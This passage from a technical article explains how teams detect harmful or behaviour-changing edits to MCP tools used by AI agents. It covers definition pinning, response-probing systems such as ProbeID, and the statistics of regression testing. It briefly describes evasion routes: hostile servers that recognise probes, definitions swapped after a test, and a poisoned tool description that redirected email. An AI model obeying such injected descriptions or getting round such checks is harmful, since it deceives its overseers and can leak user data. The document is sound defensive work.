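Blocking a server until its first review, as Trail of Bits does, at least forces the user to look at the tool descriptions. But there may be dozens of them, with no earlier version for comparison, and the user may just want to get one feature working. A company could have a specialist do this review once and distribute the approved fingerprints to everyone else. The official registry can't supply these fingerprints because it doesn't store tool definitions.

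### Approval fatigue

A pin triggers an alert for every edit it covers, and most edits are harmless. Shen and colleagues' threat catalogue includes consent fatigue, in which users approve requests out of habit. Trail of Bits warns that users who see too many alerts may miss a malicious change or stop using the protection. For organizations whose servers change often, it recommends that security engineers review the changes centrally.

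The review workload depends on the servers. At the rate Ameur and colleagues found for popular ones, someone using five servers, each updated once a month, would have about 40 changed tools to review every month. Grouping identical edits would let a reviewer approve the same new argument on dozens of tools at once.

A less sensitive fingerprint would also raise fewer alarms, but deciding what to ignore is risky. Changes in field order are probably safe to ignore, while changes in wording aren't, even when they look stylistic. It is safer to detect every change and then decide which ones need a person's attention.

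### Code that changes behind the same definition

The 52 test servers that attacked without changing their definitions would pass any comparison of definitions. According to the AI SDK's documentation, a client can't detect a change in the behavior of a remote server's tool if the tool's name, description and schema stay the same.

*ProbeID*, a system published in October 2026, addresses part of this problem by checking a tool's responses. When someone approves a tool, the system sends it up to 512 test inputs that fit its schema, and stores the responses. Later it resends a random selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the stored ones, ignoring fields that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers. It scores each comparison from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the greatest difference), and the average score is the tool's distance from the stored responses.

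If several tools are presented as the approved one, the system selects the tool closest to the record. It selects none if they are all too far from the record or if the two closest are too similar.

The researchers also used stored responses to track changes in real tools. They fixed the versions of 16 published servers and sent the same probes to 59 of their tools eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools with legitimate content updates. The distance for a tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation rose from 0.10 to 1.00 by day 55, while two related tools didn't change at all. The last three changed after the researchers reinstalled them at the same versions. They depended on a software kit that accepted a range of versions of another library, and a newer version of that library worded its error messages differently.

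The seven changes show that a fixed version number doesn't guarantee fixed behavior. None of them was evidence of malice, though, so a system that treats every new response as an attack would raise false alarms.

### What happened when an agent used the check

The researchers then tested the system with an agent on 16 benchmark tasks involving four servers. They replaced genuine tools with altered copies that had the same definitions but sometimes returned wrong values. They found the wrong values by also sending each of the agent's calls to the genuine tool and comparing the answers.

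| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls refused | None | 102 |

The benchmark's task success rate stayed at 100% in both cases. It measured whether the agent appeared to complete its task, which an agent can do even with a wrong number. Someone who looked only at that rate would have concluded that the altered tools did no harm and the check made no difference.

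The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose probes never triggered the altered behavior. One tool performed calculations on stored data, but its probes referred to data they had never created. The other tool's schema allowed only seven distinct probes. Both tools had a distance of exactly zero, so sending the same probes more often wouldn't have helped.

The check refused no calls when the tools were genuine. That is encouraging, but the test was small, with only 16 tasks on four servers, and the researchers made the altered tools themselves.

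### How many probes are enough?

The paper gives a number of probes that is enough to pick the right tool from a group of look-alikes with a chosen level of confidence:

m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n + k)/δ)

The number of probes sent to each tool is m, the number of tools in the registry is n, and the number of look-alikes added to it is k. The margin γ is the smallest gap between any wrong tool's average distance and the right tool's. The allowed chance of picking a wrong tool is δ, and ln is the natural logarithm.

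Suppose there are nine tools in total (n + k = 9), the margin is 0.5, and the allowed chance of error is 5% (δ = 0.05). Then

m > (2/0.25) × ln(18/0.05) = 8 × ln 360 ≈ 47.1,

so 48 probes are enough. Since each of the nine tools has to answer all 48, the check takes 432 calls, in addition to those that created the trusted record.

The formula works because an average over more probes is less likely to be far from its true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one tool's measured distance is off by γ/2 or more is at most 2e^(−mγ²/2). If no tool's distance is off by that much, the right tool has the smallest measured distance. Multiplying the limit by the number of tools gives an upper limit on the chance that any distance is off by that much, and requiring the result to be less than δ gives the formula.

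The number of probes needed per tool depends much more on the margin than on the number of look-alikes. With 90 tools instead of nine, 66 probes would be enough. But if the wrong tools differed from the right one by only 0.1 on average, the formula would require 1,178 probes, more than twice the system's limit of 512.

The guarantee also assumes that the right tool is in the group, the probes are random, and the response to one probe doesn't depend on earlier ones, any of which may be false. In the most familiar kind of rug pull, there is only one tool, which has changed under its old name, so the system has to compare its distance from the original with a fixed threshold. With 48 probes and the same 5% chance of error, the corresponding guarantee covers only replacements that differ from the original by more than about 0.39 on average. With 512 probes, that minimum difference falls to 0.12.

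### What response checks can't see

The system can miss a tool that does harm while returning the right answer. For example, an email tool could send each message correctly but also copy it to a stranger. Its responses might not change, so its distance from the record could stay at zero. The system also can't help if the tool was already compromised when someone recorded the trusted responses.

A tool that misbehaves only on rare inputs is hard to catch. If an altered tool responds correctly to 99% of inputs, 48 random probes have only a 38% chance of exposing it. The probes also have to stay secret, because a hostile server that recognized them could answer them correctly and change only its other responses.

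Probing also has practical drawbacks. Each probe runs the tool, so testing a tool that sends email or deletes files requires a safe copy. A full check of a slow remote tool can take minutes. When a legitimate update changes a tool's answers, someone has to approve a new record, which brings back the problem of approval fatigue.

Some of the hidden effects are visible on the machine where the server runs. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* describes detectors that use records of the files a program opens and the network connections it makes. One detector, a small language model trained on such records, caught 98.1% of the harmful sessions in the comparison with Cisco's scanner and raised false alarms in 2.6% of the rest, but it had trained on the same kinds of attack.

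The detector scored 0.922 on kinds of attack it hadn't trained on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.759 when the researchers hid the network addresses and temporary file names and retrained the detector. The test attacks had used addresses from a few ranges reserved for examples, so the detector may have partly learned to recognize details of the test. A client connected to a remote server also couldn't use the detector, because the client can't see which files that server opens or where else it sends data.

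## How can a team test whether a change altered behavior?

A team can give an agent the same tasks with the old and the new definition, repeat them enough times to average out random variation, and compare what the agent does. Detecting a fall in correct tool choice from 95% to 85% takes about 140 runs per version, far more than the eight test cases OpenAI requires when a developer first submits a server to its directory. The comparison has to cover more than task completion, because an agent can finish a task while calling the wrong tools or sending data somewhere new. Even a large test will probably miss behavior that only rare requests trigger.

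### Setting up the comparison

Take the calendar edit that added "travel or contacts" to the tool's description. To find out what the new words do, a team would:

1. Choose a set of requests and write down what the agent should do with each.
2. Fix everything else, including the exact model version, the system prompt, the settings, the other tools and their order, and the contents of the test calendar.
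3. Run every request several times with each definition, alternating between the two.
4. Save the full record of each run, with all calls, arguments, results and messages to the user.
5. Compare the records on measures chosen beforehand.

Alternating between the old and new definitions protects the comparison if the provider updates the model or an outside service changes halfway through. Changes on the team's own computer can also affect the results. In the eleven-week *ProbeID* experiment, one file tool's answers changed only because something had changed on the machine running the measurements.

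The repeats are necessary because an agent can act differently each time, even when nothing has changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, software and settings, running each ten times on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then "search" in one run and "check" in the other. That led to different tool calls, and only one run solved the task.

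Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as an expired account or a crashed test machine. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure that runs each task five times and excludes such failures. The procedure treats a run with no tool calls as a sign of technical failure. This rule can mislead a team testing a tool description, because the new wording may be why the agent stopped calling the tool.

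Recorded responses can make a test cheaper and more stable. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a system that records an agent's run and can replay some parts while running others live. Its tests distinguished faulty code from harmless changes in all six recorded failures examined, though with simulated models. A test of a new tool description has to run the model live, because the recorded answers were responses to the old text. The tools' results can still come from the recording until the agent makes a call that the recording doesn't contain.

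### What to measure

| Measure | What the calendar edit might change |
|---|---|
| Tool chosen | The agent searches the calendar for a phone number |
| Arguments | It puts a contact's full name and address in the query |
| Order of calls | It searches the calendar before the contacts app |
| Use of unedited tools | It stops calling the contacts app |
| Requests for confirmation | The user sees more prompts, or fewer |
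| Refusals | The agent declines a request it used to handle |
| Data sent out | The calendar company receives questions about other people |
| Cost | Each question takes an extra call and more time |

A test that records only whether the agent succeeded could miss all of these. In *ProbeID*, for instance, the benchmark success rate stayed at 100% while altered tools returned wrong values. *AT-AT* (2026), a paper on improving tools automatically, describes a phone company's agent that had to turn on roaming for a customer. With one set of tools, the agent found the right line from the phone number and turned roaming on. With another, it asked the customer which line to use and looked up two lines separately. Both runs got full marks, though the customer would surely have noticed the difference.

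Recording the arguments isn't always enough either. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), a call that creates a code repository and gives only its name produces a public repository in version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server and a private one in version 1.4. The agent's calls could be identical in both cases, so a test would have to check what the server created.

GitHub's engineers found records of individual runs more useful than scores when they replaced the tools in Copilot's code reviewer. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* reports that in benchmarks, the reviewer cost more and caught fewer problems with the new tools. The records showed the agent browsing widely through the code instead of starting from the proposed change. The team rewrote the tool instructions to fit a reviewer's work. In production, the average review then cost about 20% less than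 in a control group, with no sign of a drop in quality that would have stopped the release. Similar instructions didn't bring the same benefit in GitHub's general coding assistant, which often needs to browse widely.

### Choosing the tasks

The test needs requests that should use the tool, requests that shouldn't, and requests for which a similar tool is the right choice. OpenAI recommends a labeled set of direct prompts that name the product, indirect prompts that only describe what the user wants, and negative prompts that another tool should handle. For the calendar edit, these might be:

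- "Check my calendar for Friday." (direct)
- "Could I catch a 3 p.m. flight on Friday?" (indirect)
- "What's Maria's phone number?" (negative, because the contacts app should answer it)

The last request is the most informative for this edit, as long as the agent also has a contacts app in the test. If the calendar is its only tool, the team can't see whether the new wording makes the agent call the calendar instead of another tool.

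GitHub's *Measuring what matters* describes such a set-up for the company's MCP server. Each test case contains a request, the expected tool and the expected arguments, and GitHub runs the cases on several models. It scores each tool on precision (the share of its calls that were correct) and recall (the share of requests needing the tool that led to a call). Suppose ten requests need `list_issues` and ten need `search_issues`, and the model's only errors are calling `list_issues` for three of the `search_issues` requests. The precision of `list_issues` is then 10/13, or 77%, and the recall of `search_issues` is 7/10, or 70%. A team that tested only the `list_issues` requests would see a perfect score.

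GitHub also checks whether the model invents argument names, leaves out required or expected arguments, or supplies the wrong values. It calculates these measures only for calls to the correct tool, so a tool's argument scores could improve if a new description made the model avoid that tool on difficult requests. GitHub acknowledges that it has too few cases per tool. It also acknowledges that it tests only single calls, so its published method wouldn't detect a change in the order of calls.

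Smaller teams run similar tests. The developers of a server for spaceflight calculations run about 30 prompts on every proposed code change, according to astro-tools' *Eval suite*. Apify's *MCP tool selection evaluation* describes tests that run when code reaches the main branch, or earlier if someone adds a particular label to the proposed change. Neither description reports how many harmful edits the tests have caught.

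The team should also test in the client that people will use. In *Golden prompt set for ChatGPT Apps*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that indirect requests triggered an app in a separate testing program but rarely in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's own instructions and tools could explain the difference, though the developer hadn't found the cause.

### How many runs it takes

For a comparison of two success rates, the usual approximation for the number of runs per version is

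n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates. A 5% chance of a false alarm, counting changes in either direction, gives z₁ = 1.96. An 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (80% power) gives z₂ = 0.84. For a fall from 95% to 85%,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.10² ≈ 137.

Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 141, so about 140 is a fair figure. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a version that looks only for declines, which reduces the number to 109. Looking only for declines is reasonable for success rates but less so for a measure like the number of calendar calls, where a rise may matter as much as a fall.

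The number of runs increases quickly as the change gets smaller.

| Fall in correct tool choice | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 75% | About 50 |
| 95% to 85% | About 140 |
| 95% to 90% | About 430 |
| 95% to 93% | About 2,200 |

By the same formula, a test with 30 prompts, each run once per version, could reliably detect a fall from 95% only if the new rate was about 69% or lower. It would still be useful for catching an edit that breaks a tool completely.

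The 140 runs could be 140 different requests or 14 requests repeated ten times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why these aren't equivalent. With M requests run N times each, the variance of the average score is

(τ² + σ²/N) / M

where τ² measures how much the success rate differs from one request to another, and σ² measures the variation between attempts at the same request. More repeats reduce only σ²/N. Suppose the average success rate is 90% and the rates for individual requests have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is then 2.5 points with 140 different requests but 5.7 points with 14 requests repeated ten times.

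Running the same requests with both definitions removes much of this problem, because a difficult request is difficult for both. By repeating 14 requests many times, a team could then measure precisely how the edit affects those 14, but not how it affects other requests. Milletarì and Kundu point out that no number of repeats can correct an unrepresentative set.

Repeats also show how dependable the agent is. Researchers use "pass@k" for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and "pass^k" for the chance that all k do. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. Pass^k matters more to someone who relies on an agent every day. If an agent has a 95% chance of choosing the right tool on each request, it will get five in a row right 77% of the time. At 85%, this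 falls to 44%.

### What eight cases can detect

OpenAI requires exactly five positive and three negative test cases when a developer first submits an MCP server for its directory. Each positive case contains a prompt, the tools it should trigger and the expected result. Each negative case describes a request that the plugin should not carry out. The developer writes the cases and runs the positive ones before submitting.

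Suppose a team reused these eight cases to check the calendar edit, running each once per version, and the edit had lowered the rate of correct behavior from 95% to 85%. The chance of at least one failure would be 73% with the new definition and 34% with the old one, so a single failure would be weak evidence. If the old definition passed all eight cases, the new one would have to fail at least five for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided Fisher's exact test. With a true success rate of 85%, this would happen about three times in a thousand.

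Passing all three negative cases isn't very reassuring either, because the 95% upper limit on the agent's true failure rate for such requests is still 63%. OpenAI's sample cases are also easy to tell apart. For a note-taking plugin, they include a request to transfer $100, which clearly doesn't belong in a notes app. A near miss, such as a request for a phone number in the calendar test, would be more likely to expose an overly broad description.

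OpenAI's reviewers use the eight cases to try a new plugin, and they are a reasonable minimum for that. But OpenAI doesn't present them as a statistical test, and a developer whose plugin has passed review shouldn't treat them as a regression test for later edits.

Harmful events need a different calculation, because the team hopes to see none. If an agent makes no unauthorized transfer of data in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

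1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. For 300 runs, it is about 1%. An agent that handles 10,000 similar requests a day could therefore still send data to the wrong place up to 100 times a day without contradicting the test.

Measuring more things also produces more false alarms. If the edit has no effect and a team tests eight independent measures at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears significant is 34%. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are several measures. A simpler precaution is to choose one main measure before the test, such as how often the agent chooses correctly between the calendar and contacts apps, and to check any other surprising result with new runs.

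### When the overall score hides the damage

An edit usually affects only some of the requests in a test, and the unaffected requests can hide its effect. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) put seven faults into a simulated airline agent, one at a time, including a removed tool and a renamed parameter. A fault counted as detected if the success rate fell by more than 10 points and the fall was statistically significant. The benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks detected none of the seven faults, and 90 model-generated tasks detected one.

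When Yadav removed the tool for canceling reservations, the agent failed all three hand-written tasks that needed the tool and that it had passed before. Its overall score still rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because it did better on other tasks by chance. Three failures out of 50 tasks could lower the score by at most 6 percentage points, so they could not have reached the 10-point threshold on their own.

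Each task originally ran only once per version. In later repeats, each agent made 21 further attempts at the seven tasks involving the tool. The working agent passed only 3, and the agent without the tool passed none. Removing the tool did break something, but most of the working agent's original passes had been lucky.

Yadav recommends scoring the affected tasks separately. For the calendar edit, a team could report a separate score for travel and contacts questions, then check the remaining requests for side effects. A separate score helps only if the test includes relevant requests. Yadav also found that tests with 30 straightforward requests detected none of the faults, while tests of the same size that included unusual requests sometimes detected an agent that passed every customer to a human.

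Faults in permissions are especially easy to miss. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 altered versions of ten multi-agent systems and tested them in 29,601 runs. The best of three ordinary sets of tests caught 56% of the changes that should have shown up as a forbidden tool call. When the change removed a restriction, the ordinary sets caught 19% to 28%. A larger set, with a prompt for every permitted and forbidden action, caught every change.

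That perfect score is less impressive because the researchers built the larger set from the same list of permissions that they altered. Removing a restriction in their experiment also didn't make the tool usable, so those changes were less dangerous than they might appear. But the advice is sound. A team that wants to know whether an agent will delete events without permission has to include test requests that are likely to lead it to do so.

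Kahani and Bagherzadeh repeated each test three times and used the majority result. Using the majority result works well for ordinary behavior but badly for rare harm. If an agent makes a forbidden call in 10% of runs, the call will appear in at least two of three runs only 2.8% of the time. One harmful event should be enough to start an investigation.

### Testing with fewer runs

The cost of a test depends mostly on the length of the task. In Bhardwaj's experiments, which used short tasks, 100 runs cost an average of 29 cents. At that price, 140 runs with each of two definitions would cost about 80 cents. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so the same test would cost $1,400 to $4,200.

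Teams can avoid some of this cost by stopping each run after the agent's first call, which is enough to measure the initial choice of tool and its arguments. The call doesn't have to reach the server. Teams need a longer run only to see what happens next. They can also select a small set of tasks based on past runs, as in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026). But past runs may be a poor guide after a large change, and the hardest case reported in that paper is a switch to a different agent framework.

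A sequential test can also save runs by checking the results after each one. Suppose a team knows that the old definition leads to the right choice 95% of the time and wants to detect a fall to 85%. The score starts at zero. Each wrong choice adds ln(0.15/0.05), or 1.10, and each right one subtracts ln(0.95/0.85), or 0.11. The test flags the new definition if the score reaches 2.77 and passes it if the score falls to −1.56. The new definition is therefore flagged if the first three choices are wrong, and it passes if the first 15 are right.

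These limits allow roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the fall. The test would need about 27 runs on average, compared with about 44 for an equivalent fixed-size test. Both tests need far fewer than 140 runs per version because they assume the old success rate is known, so a team that doesn't know it has to measure it first.

In Bhardwaj's experiment, a sequential test ended every check after exactly 22 runs instead of 100, presumably because the agents passed every run. This was close to the best case, since a few failures would have required more runs.

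Checking an ordinary significance test after each run and stopping once the result is significant makes a false alarm more likely, because every check is another opportunity for one. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, explains a newer approach as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. If that claim is true, the bet is fair, so the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 is at most 5%. The team can check as often as it likes and stop when the stake has grown 20-fold. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies this method to AI systems, including audits in which earlier results determine what to test next.

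### Behavioral fingerprints

Bhardwaj also tried to get more information from each run with a behavioral fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers covering which tools the agent called, how many steps it took, whether it made and recovered from errors, how long its output was, and what the run cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions. The test could detect an agent that still answers correctly but now makes twice as many tool calls.

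Bhardwaj's main result, 86% "detection power" for fingerprints and none for pass/fail tests, isn't yet evidence that fingerprints can detect a harmful edit. Bhardwaj had not put any faults into the agents, and their success rate stayed at 100% throughout. The pass/fail tests therefore correctly showed no fall in success, and some of the differences detected with fingerprints may have been false alarms. The paper describes experiments with deliberate faults as still in preparation.

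Bhardwaj also claims that the full system reduces the cost of testing to zero by analyzing stored runs. The paper explains that this doesn't work for comparing a new version with an old one, because the stored runs don't include the new version. A team can reuse its records of the old calendar definition if the model and tools haven't changed since, but it still has to run the agent with the new definition.

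### Changing models, rare triggers and familiar questions

The effect of wording differs by model, so a company with one agent should repeat the test whenever it changes models. The developer of a public server can at least test several popular models, as GitHub does. It also helps to keep running the old definition as a control, because if behavior changes with both definitions, the model or its surroundings probably changed.

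Rare triggers are a more serious problem because tests can easily miss them. Suppose an edit causes harm in one of every 10,000 ordinary requests. A test with 300 runs has a 3% chance of encountering it, and the team would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. If the trigger is a particular name or date, repeating requests that don't contain it will never reveal the harm. *MCPShield* (2026) also warns that harmful behavior may appear only after repeated calls or a gradual change in the server, so tests that start every run afresh could miss it.

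A team is more likely to catch a change in behavior if it also tests tools unrelated to the edited one. In Invariant Labs' email demonstration, the poisoned definition of an addition tool changed where messages went, and testing only the addition tool would have missed this. A team could include tasks with email and files, put fake passwords in the test account, and check whether any leave the account. Limits on what the agent can access are still necessary because tests can't cover every possible trigger.

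The person who edits a definition may also know the test questions. An honest developer could keep adjusting the description until those questions pass, and a dishonest one could write an instruction that affects only other requests. OpenAI's eight cases have this weakness because the developer writes them. Someone else should keep a second set of requests that the editor hasn't seen, and replace some of them after each test. The team should also test the exact text that the client will store and use, because a hostile server could otherwise send one definition during the test and another afterward.

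### Fitting the test to the edit

Running hundreds of tests for every corrected comma would waste money and delay useful fixes. A team could start with something like the following.

| Edit | Test |
|---|---|
| Spelling or punctuation | A short sequential test, extended if anything unusual appears |
| New wording about what the tool does or when to use it | About 140 runs per version on the requests it could affect, with similar tools available |
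| A tool added or removed | The same test, including tasks that belong to similar tools |
| A changed parameter, default or list of values | Agent runs, plus direct calls that check what the server does when the argument is present or missing |
| A changed annotation | A check of each client setting to see when it asks for confirmation, plus a short agent test |
| A new ability to delete, spend or send data | At least 300 runs with fake data, review by a person, and strict permissions |

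The annotation test can be small because a client's confirmation rule is usually ordinary software. If the client runs a tool marked read-only without asking for confirmation, it should do so every time, so the test doesn't need 140 repeats. The agent test covers the possibility that the model also reads the annotation.

The number of test runs should increase with the possible harm. A 10-point fall in correct calendar searches may be a nuisance, while a 1% chance of deleting the wrong event could be unacceptable. A team that can't do enough runs to rule out the harm can instead require confirmation before the action.

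OWASP advises releasing edits in stages. The team can then track the same measures among the first users, whose requests will include some the team didn't anticipate. OpenAI recommends reviewing tool-call records weekly and repeating the test prompts periodically, especially after adding tools or changing structured fields.
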